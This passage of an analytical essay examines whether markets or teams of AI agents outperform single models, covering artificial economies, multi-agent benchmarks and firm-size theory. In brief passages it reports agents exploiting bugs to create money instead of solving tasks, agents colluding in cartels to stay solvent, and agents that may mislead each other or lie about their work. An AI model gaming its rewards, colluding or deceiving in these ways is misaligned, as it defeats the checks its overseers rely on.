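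They also explained that hardly anyone was running software this way because, for small jobs, negotiating and keeping accounts take more resources than they save. They therefore expected large systems to contain many groups of programs, each centrally directed and trading with the other groups.

The rules of trade also matter. Miller and Drexler's companion paper, *Comparative Ecology* (1988), compares markets with biological ecosystems. Animals can eat each other, but a trader in a market without force has to offer something others want.

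### Who deserves the credit?

A market of programs also has to reward the right ones. When a program wins a game of checkers, some of its early moves made the win possible and others nearly lost the game, but the reward comes only at the end. The credit-assignment problem is deciding how much each move contributed to the result.

Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, proposed using payments to assign credit. His system uses simple rules, each specifying an action to take under certain conditions. Rules bid for the right to act. A winner pays its bid to the preceding rule, which set up the situation, and a rule active when the task succeeds collects the reward.

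Suppose A, B and C act in that order, with bids of 2, 3 and 5, and the final reward is 10. Nobody acts before A, so A pays the house.

| Actor | Pays | Receives | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 to the house | 3 from B | 1 |
| B | 3 to A | 5 from C | 2 |
| C | 5 to B | 10 as the reward | 5 |

B makes a profit without receiving the reward, because it leaves the task in a state that C will pay 5 to take over. If B did useless work, C wouldn't bid and B would lose 3. An actor that takes money without doing work that helps the next actor will therefore tend to lose its wealth.

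These gains shrink with practice. In Holland's version, a rule bids a fixed share β of its wealth s, so each time it wins, its wealth changes to

s − βs + income.

This stops changing when βs equals the income. C's bid therefore climbs from 5 towards 10, which raises B's income and then B's bid. Eventually all three bids approach 10 and each actor roughly breaks even. By then, the price at each step shows what the task is worth from that point on.

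The weakness is that rewards travel back slowly, by about one step each time the system repeats the whole sequence, so an actor a hundred steps from the end would need about a hundred repetitions to benefit. Holland's remedy was a general rule that stays active throughout a plan, such as "going home". Because the rule is active both at the start and when the reward arrives, it can pay the first actor the next time the plan runs. The system still has to repeat the plan for this to work.

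### The Hayek machine

Holland's systems rarely linked more than a few rules together. Eric Baum, a computer scientist, thought the systems had the wrong economic rules, and named his own artificial economy after Hayek. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996) reported that prices in this economy came to estimate future reward, and that new agents could enter only if they were more useful than their direct competitors.

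*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes a later version, in which the agents were small programs that began as random code. Before each auction, every agent simulated its actions and estimated the value of the result. It could bid up to that amount if it had the money. The winner paid the previous winner, carried out its actions, and then owned the whole puzzle until another agent bought it.

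Agents that had made enough money produced mutated children, gave them starting capital, and took about a tenth of the children's profits. Every agent paid a tiny tax on the computing it used, and agents that lost money disappeared.

The main test was a puzzle called Blocks World. A program has to copy the colours of one stack of blocks onto another, moving one block at a time and using only two spare stacks. It earns nothing until the copy is complete. In the best run, the economy solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks in three colours, through chains of hundreds of agents. The agents had divided the work without instructions. A few removed wrong blocks, about a thousand specialised in adding right ones, and others signalled when the stack was complete.

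Competing learning methods solved puzzles with at most eight blocks. But both figures rely on a built-in function that counts how many blocks are already correct. Without it, the economy solved puzzles with about 50 blocks, and a neural network solved puzzles with four. People can write a program for this puzzle quite easily, so the achievement was learning the solution from random code.

The approach reached its limits on harder puzzles. On Rubik's cube, the economy learned to complete the first layer and part of the second, then stopped improving. In Rush Hour, where players slide cars around a crowded grid, it solved 15 of the 40 puzzles across all its runs, but never more than nine in one run. Baum and Durdanovic explain that the next useful piece of code for the cube was too long for random mutation to find. The economy was good at combining pieces of code, but random mutation had to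 produce each piece first.

### Why theft had to be impossible

Baum and Durdanovic credit their results to conserved money and secure property. Whatever one agent pays, another receives, so the agents as a group can get richer only by earning more from the puzzle. One agent could still get richer by robbing another, so everything also has an owner who can refuse to sell.

The researchers tested this by changing the rules. In one experiment, they made each bidder's chance of winning proportional to its bid, so an owner could lose the puzzle to a low bidder that would ruin its work. Even a small chance of this at each auction would ruin most long chains. The modified economy never solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with the hint.

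Breaking the other rule was just as harmful. When bugs in the code let agents create money, the agents immediately exploited them and stopped cooperating on puzzles. When the tax was too high, money drained away and the economy collapsed. Holland's systems had a similar fault. Rules active at the moment of success shared the reward, so a rule could profit from being active then even if it did harm.

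### An economy of language models

Random mutation is a poor way to find long pieces of code, but a language model can write them. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine with agents that run on language models. In each experiment, all the agents share one model, whose parameters never change. They differ in their prompts and sometimes in their tools. An agent's prompt is the set of written instructions that determines when it becomes active and what it does.

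At every step, the agents that have woken up bid in an auction. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, and the last agent to act collects a reward that depends on the outcome. Agents also pay periodic rent, so idle ones slowly run out of money. The model writes new variants of the richest agents' prompts and corrected versions of bankrupt agents' prompts.

An agent's bid never changes. A newcomer bids slightly more than its strongest competitor, which guarantees it one trial. Suppose an agent bids 5 for work that earns 8. It makes money, so newcomers arrive with bids of 5.1, then 5.2. Bids rise toward 8 and stop there, because an agent that bids more loses money and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues also tried letting the model choose the bids, but fixed bids worked better.

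They tested the economy on five kinds of task:

- **Mathematics.** The agents solved competition problems from a benchmark called MATH. Planners, executors and verifiers could each write only a few sentences at a time.
- **Financial research.** Agents answered questions about company filings. There were four tools, and each agent could use only one.
- **Scientific research.** Agents with different roles worked on open-ended questions.
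- **Chip design.** The agents looked for efficient ways to run 24 parts of a neural network on a specialised chip. The score multiplies energy by time, so lower is better.
- **Data transfer.** In a task called Cloudcast, they improved a program that sends data between cloud providers as cheaply as possible.

The comparisons include single agents with full access to the tools, and GEA, in which such agents improve by sharing their experience. In Multi-Agent Debate, restricted agents talk to each other but don't trade. OpenEvolve improves programs by repeatedly mutating them, and DOSA is a specialised method for chip design that uses no language model.

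| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, with Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9% on average, 57.0% in the best run | Single agent 51.9% |
| MATH, with Gemma-2-9B | 45.1% | Single agent 44.3% |
| Financial research | 52.5% on average, 65.0% in the best run | Single agent 45.0%, GEA 50.0%, debate 50.0% |
| Scientific research | 8.5% on average, 20.0% at best | GEA 1.8% on average, 5.0% at best |
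| Chip design (lower is better) | 39.3 | Single agent 43.1, DOSA 80.2 |
| Data transfer cost (lower is better) | 673 on average, 657 in the best run | OpenEvolve 930, best of repeated attempts by agents that didn't evolve 999 |

The headline claim that the economy beats a stronger single agent at mathematics is based on the economy's best run. On average, the economy scored eight points lower than a single unrestricted agent. That average is still impressive, because the economy's agents can write only fragments and scored 15.9% before training. But the researchers imposed that restriction themselves, and the economy roughly made up for it.

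The finance and science tests had only 20 questions each, so chance alone can easily move a score near 50% by 11 points either way, which is more than the economy's average lead in finance. In science, the economy's best result was equivalent to four correct answers, compared with one for GEA.

The data transfer result is the most convincing, because the gap is large and every method used the same model. But the paper gives 673 as an average in one place and as the best result in another. The economy needed only 30 rounds, compared with OpenEvolve's 300, though a single round of the economy could involve more than twenty steps.

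### How much of the gain comes from trade?

Qi and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time on the financial questions.

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full economy | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| No auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| No variants of successful agents | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| No corrected versions of failed agents | 26.0% | 40.0% |

Removing the auction lowered the score least, by less than one question out of 20. Most of the benefit seems to have come from the way the system replaced and rewrote agents. Payments help decide which agents are replaced and rewritten, so this comparison doesn't measure everything that trade contributes. On MATH, changing the rent or the size of the reward lowered the average by two to five points.

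In one experiment, researchers added a generalist with all four finance tools, but it did not displace the specialists. It produced a few descendants before its group shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. The specialists' instructions had become very precise about one tool, while the generalist's had become a long list of general cautions. This supports Drexler's expectation that specialists will last, but only weakly, because the agents differed by a page of instructions that anyone could copy.

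The science experiment suggests the opposite. An early success on a physics problem took ten steps and all five kinds of agent, with verifiers repeatedly checking the executor's work. Over time, the executor's instructions came to include most of those checks. A later problem took three steps and got full marks, and the verifiers were still available but didn't activate. Some later problems still needed long chains. But here the market had replaced several agents with one better agent, much as stronger models have reduced the need for a patchwork.

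### Agents that want a profit

The agents in these economies can't refuse to take part, but real owners, who want to make money, can. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) studied chains of language-model agents, each trying to maximise its own profit.

Suppose the best agent values a job at 10, the next best values it at 8, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The best agent wins, pays 8 and makes a profit of 2. If an exact copy of the best agent also bids, the second-highest bid rises to 10 and the profit disappears. Earlier theory had relied on such copies to make prices accurate, but no owner would want to create them, and nobody has much reason to enter a market where they would earn nothing.

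Too little competition is also a problem. If only one agent can do the next step, it can buy the work so far for almost nothing. The agents before it then can't cover their costs, and the chain breaks. A company that controlled one essential step, perhaps because only its model was good enough, could drive down the pay of everyone who worked on the task earlier.

Gemp and colleagues found that markets work between these extremes, when several agents can do a job at different costs and with different reliability. The agents made a profit and solved more tasks than the centrally directed systems they were compared with. However, language models estimate their own costs and chances of success poorly, so the researchers trained a small extra network to set each agent's bids.

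### From artificial economies to real ones

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what counted as success and paid only for that. The definition in *A Survey of Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) requires somebody to supply a score for the system as a whole. A real market has no such score. Its customers will pay for working code and new medicines, but also for gambling apps and chatbots that flatter them. Since people buy almost every kind of cognitive work, a market could still become very capable, but its abilities would grow fastest in the kinds of work people spend the most on.

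Customers also have to recognise good work. Suppose a careful analysis is worth $8 to a buyer and costs $5 to produce, while a careless one is worth nothing and costs $1. If half the analyses on sale are careless and buyers can't tell which, they will pay at most $4. Careful sellers lose money at that price and leave, which lowers the average quality further. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using second-hand cars as his example. A maths benchmark avoids the problem because there is an answer key, but someone who buys legal advice may not discover a mistake for years, and until then the bucket brigade would reward every agent that contributed to the mistake.

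Property is also less secure outside a simulation. The Hayek machine could give one agent ownership of everything that mattered. Outside it, nobody owns the air, so a factory can pollute it without paying the people who breathe it, and the price of its goods doesn't reflect the harm. Fraud, like the bugs that let Baum's agents create money, is a way to profit without producing anything of value. Miller and Drexler noted that a computer system can make a forbidden action impossible, whereas the law can only punish it. In a network of agents with different owners, payment software could stop an agent from spending money it doesn't have, but not from lying about its work.

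Bankruptcy doesn't always remove cheats either. Qi and colleagues show that agents who collude can move money among themselves to keep each other solvent. Such a cartel survives if it breaks even in its dealings with outsiders, and it may become a monopoly.

Human markets have all these faults and still coordinate work as complicated as making computer chips, so the faults don't rule out a very capable market of AI agents. But they would probably make it perform worse than the same agents could under a researcher's rules.

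A more basic difference is that Hayek's argument depends on people knowing different things, but the agents in *Economy of Minds* share one model and therefore its knowledge. Each finance agent had only one tool because the researchers withheld the other three. In a real economy, some information stays with its owners, as a hospital's patient records do. Agents acting for such owners could together solve problems that no single company's model could, however capable, because it would lack the information. Gemp and colleagues come closest to testing this by giving agents access to different collections of documents.

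## Whether many AI agents outperform the best single one

Ten agents may beat one because they work well together, or only because they use ten times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's research tool, in which a lead agent sends several copies of Claude to look into different parts of a question. The tool scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's own test, but it also used 3.75 times as many tokens.

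A fair test gives the single agent and the group the same total budget. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) distinguishes scaling up, which spends the whole budget on one agent so that it can think for longer or make more attempts, from scaling out, which divides the budget among many agents.

### Teams on the same budget

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). In an independent team, the agents don't communicate, and a program combines their answers. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work. In a decentralised team, the agents communicate directly with each other. A hybrid team has both an orchestrator and direct communication between agents. The researchers tested 260 combinations of team, task and model, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.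 They gave the single agent and the teams the same tools, instructions and computing budget.

The results depended mostly on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team did 80.8% better than a single agent, enough to raise a score of 30% to 54%. This work divides easily, since one agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its debts. Decentralised teams did 9.2% better at searching the web. But in PlanCraft, a game that requires many steps in the right order, every kind of team did worse than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

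In PlanCraft, each step depends on the ones before, so a team can do little in parallel. When four agents share a fixed token budget, each gets a quarter of it and has to use some of that on messages. A message leaves out much of what its sender knows, whereas a single agent can look back over everything it has done.

Teams of agents can also amplify mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, because nothing stopped one agent's mistake from reaching the final answer. An orchestrator that checked the agents' work reduced the factor to 4.4.

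Adding agents also tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. If that holds generally, a team that improves results with today's model may worsen them on the same task with next year's. The threshold is a rough guide, though, because the statistical model behind it explains only about 37% of the variation in performance.

### More agents or longer thinking

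In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive, which plans the work and can hire up to eight specialists. These are copies of the same model with different instructions. The agents share files, post on a message board and can read each other's work in full. In training, they received a single shared reward for the company's result, and a time limit gave them a reason to work in parallel.

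The researchers compared the finished organisation with a single agent and with two other ways to use more computing power. In one, a single agent couldn't submit its answer until it had written as many tokens as the organisation. In the other, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model picked the best answer.

| Test | Single agent | Organisation with up to eight hires | One agent thinking longer | Best of eight separate attempts |
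|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proofs (IMO-ProofBench-Advanced) | 23.8% | 39.0% | 38.8% | 34.8% |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4% | 37.0% | 33.0% | 25.2% |
| Financial work (FrontierFinance) | 38.1% | 42.5% | 43.7% | 41.7% |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp-Internal) | 19.3% | 28.0% | 20.7% | 35.8% |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4% | 50.5% | 56.4% | 48.7% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 48.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 49.4% |

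On the 11 tests where the organisation beat the single agent, letting the single agent think longer produced about four-fifths of the gain, so most of the gain came from extra computing power rather than teamwork. The organisation kept a lead on JobBench, where agents can divide the work. Separate attempts did best at finding obscure facts, probably because one of eight searches often succeeds and the right answer is easy to recognise. Over the 14 tests with all the comparisons, the organisation was less than a point ahead of the separate attempts.

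The organisation was much faster, however, taking 48 minutes on an average proof compared with 132 minutes for one agent thinking longer. Across 12 tests, it needed about a third of that agent's time and a little over half the time of the separate attempts. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from the agents' logs, assuming a fixed writing speed, so the times exclude delays from busy servers.

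Larger organisations weren't reliably better. The score on proofs reached 45.2% with up to four hires and fell to 39.0% with up to eight. In a betting simulation, the single agent lost about 4% of its money and the largest organisation lost 23%.

### Why extra agents repeat each other

The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann reported in 1913 that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as more people join in. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, looked for a similar loss among AI agents. They start from a standard formula in statistics. If N agents give answers with an average correlation of ρ, they provide as much information as

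N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent agents. Thirty agents with a correlation of zero count as thirty. With a correlation of 0.5 they count as about 1.9, and even a million would count as just under two.

The correlation may fall as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna write it as

ρ = cN^(−β),

where c and β are constants that depend on the models, the task and the way the agents communicate. If β is 0, the correlation never falls and the team can't be worth more than 1/c independent agents. If β is between 0 and 1, the team's value keeps growing, but more and more slowly. With a β of 0.25, for instance, a large team has to become sixteen times larger to double its value. Only a β of 1 or more makes the value grow in proportion to the number of agents. The formula fitted all 44 combinations of model, task and conditions that the researchers tried, and results from teams of up to five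 predicted the results for thirty fairly well.

In the main experiments, agents answered a question alone, then revised their answers twice after seeing what the others had written. On hard multiple-choice questions, thirty debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one. Their first answers already had a correlation of 0.97, so they had little to debate. On maths problems, the correlation started at 0.51, but debate raised it to 0.78, and thirty agents produced only as much variety as about 1.8 independent agents. Agents that revised their answers without seeing anyone else's produced as much variety as about six.

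Bertalanič and Fortuna also tried a placebo, showing agents answers to unrelated questions. On the maths problems, this worked about as well as letting them reread their own answers. Rereading improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points, and real debate scored within three points of rereading. Much of the benefit credited to debate therefore seems to come from answering a second time.

These experiments mostly used small models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and every agent answered the same question. The ceiling matters less if agents do different jobs, such as translation and accounting, because they can be useful without disagreeing with each other.

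Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, had one to eight copies of a model answer questions in a shared conversation. Small models did worse in groups than alone. Larger models tended to improve as copies were added, up to a point, and then decline. Adding copies also lengthens the conversation, which might itself confuse the models, so the researchers padded every conversation to the same length with filler. Even so, one 72-billion-parameter model's score in abstract algebra rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Li and colleagues attribute such declines to coordination overhead. But they asked only 17 questions per subject, three times each, so the fall from four agents to eight is a difference of only four answers out of 51.

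### How quickly the returns shrink

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes a simple rule for large groups of agents in his essay *Swarm Scaling*, from September 2026. As quoted by Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If each of N agents uses t tokens, the group is then worth a single agent with

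N^λ × t

tokens, where λ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Economists call λ the "stepping on toes" parameter, because it measures how much researchers get in each other's way. In Ord's example, four agents matched one agent with half as many tokens each. They used twice as many tokens in total but could finish in half the time.

The rule has a striking consequence for fair comparisons. If N agents share a fixed budget of B tokens, each gets B/N, and the group is worth

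N^λ × B/N = B / N^(1−λ).

This is less than B for any group of two or more agents. At a λ of 0.5, four agents sharing one agent's budget do only as well as one agent with half that budget. Speed would then be the only reason to use a group.

But one agent can use only so many tokens well. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it often does worse as the text gets longer. Epoch AI argued in 2025 that a single agent couldn't use as many tokens as a team unless models got better at handling long texts. Beyond the number of tokens one agent can use well, a group can get better results from the same number of tokens, though that limit rises as models improve.

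*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) provides some evidence that groups do better. The researchers divided 100 copies of a 27-billion-parameter model into teams of different sizes. Medium-sized teams beat both a hundred separate agents and one team of a hundred. The first 20 separate agents achieved 60% to 94% of the eventual gain, while teams kept improving for longer. Teams of ten also overtook a frontier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at equal cost. That comparison favors the small model, because the researchers used the cost of running it but the price OpenAI charges for Sol.

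Teams of commercial models had less of an advantage in Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026). It tested GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on building software, each at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, but the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, for Sol at medium effort. Vals AI suggests that customers also consider running a single agent at higher reasoning effort.

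Groups can keep working together at much larger sizes. In *Agensh* (2026), up to 1,024 agents organised themselves to rebuild pandoc, a document converter. After six hours, a single agent's version passed 34% of the tests, compared with 51% for 128 agents and 55% for 1,024. Each doubling of the number of agents added about 2.4 percentage points up to 128 agents and 1.4 after that. But larger groups also had more computing power. A thousand agents can write up to a thousand times as much as one in six hours, so the experiment can't show whether one agent would have caught up if it had run for weeks.

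*AIRA_2* (2026) uses a formula to predict how AI research agents perform. For N agents working for time t, the score is

P = 100 × g / (g + 1), where g = α log(γt + 1) log(βN + 1),

and α, β and γ are constants. Going from 100 to 1,000 agents adds about as much to g as going from 10 to 100 did. The formula also implies that enough agents would eventually score 100%. However, the researchers chose a formula with that property, and it may not be true of problems that require an idea none of the agents can have.

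### Teams of a hundred and ten thousand agents

Frontier developers have tried larger teams of much stronger models. Anthropic tested groups of one to a hundred agents running on Claude Opus 5.5. The model's *System Card* (2026) also includes tests with time limits. Zarov and colleagues repeated a test of this kind with Avalon, giving it and a single agent 3, 5, 10 or 20 minutes to research a question. Avalon did worse only with the three-minute limit, when planning and hiring took up too much of the time.

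A time limit suits customers in a hurry, but it favours teams, because eight agents can read and write up to eight times as much as one in ten minutes. The system card also states that Opus 5.5 is still far from replacing Anthropic's own research scientists and engineers, even though the company can run many copies of it together.

The largest case comes from OpenAI, which in 2026 solved the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations for fluid motion always have smooth solutions in three dimensions. According to Zarov and colleagues, the group that produced the final proof had about 10,000 agents working at the same time.

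No team of human mathematicians had managed this, so it is the best evidence that a very large group of agents can do exceptional work. It is much less clear how much the group's size mattered, because researchers steered the agents and OpenAI didn't report a single-agent run for comparison. A hundred agents might have found the proof more slowly, or the same agents might have failed without human direction. VentureBeat also reported that OpenAI couldn't rule out having benefited from a researcher's private data in Codex, its coding agent.

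### Debates inside one model

The line between one agent and many is blurry, because reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can hold a kind of debate with themselves. Evans, Agüera y Arcas and others discovered this and, in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), tested whether the debates help.

In a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, researchers found a pattern of activity linked to expressions of surprise or realisation in conversation. When they strengthened it, the model's accuracy on a number puzzle rose from about 27% to 55%. This suggests that the conversational style helps cause better reasoning, though the gain could come simply from the model stopping to check its arithmetic.

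The models learned to use discussion without being told to, which supporters of the collective view can take as a sign that it is a good way to solve hard problems. Supporters of the single-project view can reply that one model was enough. The results from Avalon support that reply, since an agent that has to keep thinking can use the time to argue with itself, and doing so recovered most of the team's advantage.

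When one model debates itself, every side draws on the same training, so none can supply a fact that the model never learned. A debate between separately trained models may not have this limit. Researchers could test how much this matters by comparing one model debating itself with several companies' models debating each other, using the same computing power for both.

*Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, a blog post replying to an essay in *Science* by Evans and his colleagues, objects to any argument by analogy with human society. Groups of people produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and according to the post, nobody knows which would dominate among AI agents. The objection is reasonable, but the experiments with teams are more useful here because they measure the balance directly, at least for particular tasks.

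### Faster or smarter?

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that more agents mainly add speed. They can solve many problems sooner, but the gains on harder problems shrink quickly and may stop. He finds that the gains in experiments on groups of agents are far smaller than those assumed in models of an intelligence explosion. He also notes that OpenAI came to use 124 times as many tokens per researcher while running only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. A shortage of chips may explain part of that gap, since experiments need computing power as well as planning.

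Naam's conclusion fits most of the evidence from fair comparisons. It is less certain for huge groups, because he extends curves measured with about a hundred agents to a billion. He would like more data and says the returns could change. Noah Smith, the economics writer who published the essay on his blog, isn't sure how much the argument matters while the models themselves are improving so steadily.

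Speed also counts towards superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues' standard is what a large group of experts could do by working on a problem for ten years. A group of agents that reliably did the same work in one year would come close to meeting that standard, even if it had no ideas beyond the experts' reach. Speed helps much less if all the agents are stuck because they lack the same idea.

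In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) examines what this means for AI research. He gives the example of engineers trying to lower the cost of making robots at a robot factory. However many engineers join the team, they can't double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, build and test one improvement before they can work on the next. Trammell uses "parallelization technology" to mean tools that let people work at the same time, such as an accurate simulator of the factory that engineers could use to test many changes at once.

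In his model, useful research effort is limited to the smaller of two amounts, the effort available and the effort that current tools can put to use. Suppose a company runs a million AI researchers, but its tools let only 10,000 of them work without repeating each other. Adding another million researchers would not increase useful effort, but tools that let 20,000 work without repetition would double it.

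Whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion then depends on how fast these tools improve:

- If they keep up with the growth in research effort, the explosion happens as standard models predict.
- If they improve faster than technology in general but more slowly than research effort, an explosion still happens but takes longer.
- If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise further and further.

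Trammell thinks AIs doing research will be easier to coordinate than human researchers. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can exchange code and results without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain from this. But some experiments can't start until others finish, and extra copies can't shorten that wait.

Nobody has measured how fast parallelization technology improves in AI research, so we can't yet use the model to tell which case is most likely. Under the model, though, forecasts that assume output will rise with the number of AI researchers depend on that rate. This applies to a single company's research agents as much as to a market of them, so it weakens the case for one project pulling ahead as well as the case for a market.

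### Training agents to cooperate and differ

Most of these limits come from current agents, and developers can change them. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that teams relied too much on handwritten instructions. In Anthropic's research tool, for example, engineers had fixed the agents' roles and the rules for how many to use. Epoch AI expected developers to train models to make those choices themselves.

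Avalon is an early test of that idea. During training, the organisation's average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. When the researchers put two other models into the same kind of organisation, each did worse than a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, though this may just be because the software was unfamiliar to them. Avalon's agents also learned to organise themselves differently. In software projects, the share of hires with a lead role rose from about 1% to 11%, and the share of all projects in which agents reviewed each other's work rose from 40% to 67%. But even after training, the organisation had no clear lead over a single agent that thought for longer, using the same number of tokens.

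Greater diversity among agents may help more. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of a model share its biases and are much less varied than a human team. But neural networks are far easier to alter than brains, so he thinks AI teams could eventually become more varied than human ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna found some evidence for this. Teams that mixed models from three developers had a lower correlation, and mixing developers was the only change tested that exceeded the ceiling. Changing which agents communicated with each other wasn't enough to exceed it. Variety alone isn't enough either, since a weak model can differ from the others by being wrong more often.

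This is the best experimental reason to expect a market to provide something that copies of one model can't. Competing developers use somewhat different data and methods, so their models are likely to have different blind spots. A single company could get some of the same benefit by deliberately training varied models or by paying for access to its rivals' models.

### Agents with different owners

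In nearly all these experiments, the agents had one owner who wanted all of them to succeed. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) distinguishes this from cases where agents acting for different people and organisations negotiate prices, make bookings and decide who gets on a shortlist. Agents in a market may gain by withholding information or misleading each other, so results from cooperative teams don't transfer directly.

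There is little evidence about agents with different owners. Gemp and colleagues' experiments with auctions are promising, but the researchers wrote the rules and judged the results. In 2025 Microsoft researchers built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which 100 agents acting for customers dealt with 300 acting for businesses. The top models came close to the best possible outcome when the search tool gave them ideal candidates. They did much worse as the market grew, and every model strongly tended to accept the first offer it received. As a result, replying quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times more than offering something better, so a market like that would reward fast agents over capable ones.

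In Project Deal, a small market run by Anthropic, Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees. They made 186 deals worth about $4,000 in total. People represented by a stronger model got better prices, and those with a weaker one generally didn't notice the disadvantage. The agents could negotiate without help, but selling belongings doesn't require a group to solve a problem that its members can't solve alone.

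The largest gathering of agents with different owners is probably Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. It claimed 1.5 million agents within days, though the security company Wiz found only about 17,000 people behind them. After the site had passed two million agents, *Superminds Test* tried to measure its collective intelligence, defined as the group outperforming its best member. The researchers used their own agents to post problems and observe how others responded. The community didn't outperform individual frontier models at hard reasoning, rarely combined information held by different agents, and often failed at very simple coordination. Few discussions went beyond a single reply.

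Moltbook is a clear counterexample to the idea that connecting enough agents is sufficient to make them intelligent as a group. But it is a poor model of an agent economy, because nobody paid the agents for good answers and they lost nothing by ignoring a question. A better test would be to pay agents with different owners to solve hard problems, and compare their results with those of a single frontier model given the same budget.

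## Whether the agents would trade in markets or work inside one firm

If large groups of agents come to outperform any human organisation, the agents in such a group might belong to thousands of owners who buy and sell each other's services, or they might all work for one company. Economists' standard way of thinking about this choice comes from Ronald Coase, who asked in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) why firms exist.

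### Why firms exist

People in a market move to jobs that pay more, while a worker inside a firm changes departments because a manager tells them to. If prices coordinate work as well as economists believed, it isn't obvious why anyone needs the manager.

Coase's answer was that using a market is costly, because a buyer has to find out prices and negotiate a contract for each exchange. Buyers also often don't know in advance exactly what they will need. An employment contract avoids much of this, because the worker agrees to follow instructions within limits and the employer can settle the details later.

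Coase then had to explain why one big firm doesn't do everything. He thought managing gets harder as a firm grows, and that managers then make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore expands until doing one more job itself would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

Suppose the transaction costs of buying a service are $100 per job, while managing the nth job in-house costs $n. The firm will do 100 jobs itself and buy the rest. If AI halves both costs, the firm will still do 100. If AI makes managing ten times cheaper and buying only twice as cheap, the firm will do 500. If AI makes buying ten times cheaper and managing only twice as cheap, the firm will do 20. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which could make firms larger or smaller depending on which cost it reduced more.

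### How large a firm of agents could grow

*Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this reasoning to firms that employ people, AI agents or both. It distinguishes competence, how good workers are at their tasks, from coordination, how well they work together. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size, while coordination determines how large a firm can usefully grow.

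In their illustrative example, a firm has m workers with competence L and coordination ability y. Each worker produces

L × e^(1.75m/(1 + m)) × (1 + m)^(y − 1).

The middle factor is the benefit of dividing the work, which rises quickly in a small firm and then levels off. When y is below 1, the last factor is a loss that grows as each worker has more colleagues to coordinate with. Output per worker is highest when

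m = 1.75/(1 − y) − 1.

L doesn't appear in this formula. Workers who are twice as competent produce twice as much, but the best size for their firm stays the same.

| Coordination (y) | Best size | Output per worker at that size, if L is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 workers | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 34 workers | 4.6 |
| 0.99 | 174 workers | 5.4 |
| 1 | No finite best size | Approaches 5.8 as the firm grows |

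The example sets y at 0.75 for ordinary human specialists. Many real firms have far more than six employees, so the numbers only illustrate how the mechanism works.

When y reaches 1, the loss from coordination disappears, and a larger firm always produces slightly more per worker than a smaller one, though the gains shrink towards zero. Above 1, output per worker grows without limit, so a big enough firm can undercut any smaller competitor. Imas and colleagues call AI with this ability "supercooperative".

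Today's agents seem to be well below the threshold. Imas and colleagues cite Toby Ord's estimates of 0.48 to 0.68 for groups of agents. With those values, the formula gives a best size of two to four agents. The comparison is loose because the estimates are in tokens rather than output and leave out the value of finishing sooner.

### A sudden shift to one large firm

Imas and colleagues prove that in a very large market, production is spread across many firms with tiny shares when AI coordination is below the threshold, but almost all output comes from an AI-staffed firm about as large as the market when coordination is above it. They point out that if an economy is already close to the threshold, an improvement in coordination too small to show up on any benchmark could reorganise it.

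The giant firm might later employ fewer agents. As coordination continues to improve, each agent produces more, and customers will only buy so much.

The proof relies on several assumptions:

- Anyone can rent any number of copies of the same AI at a fixed price.
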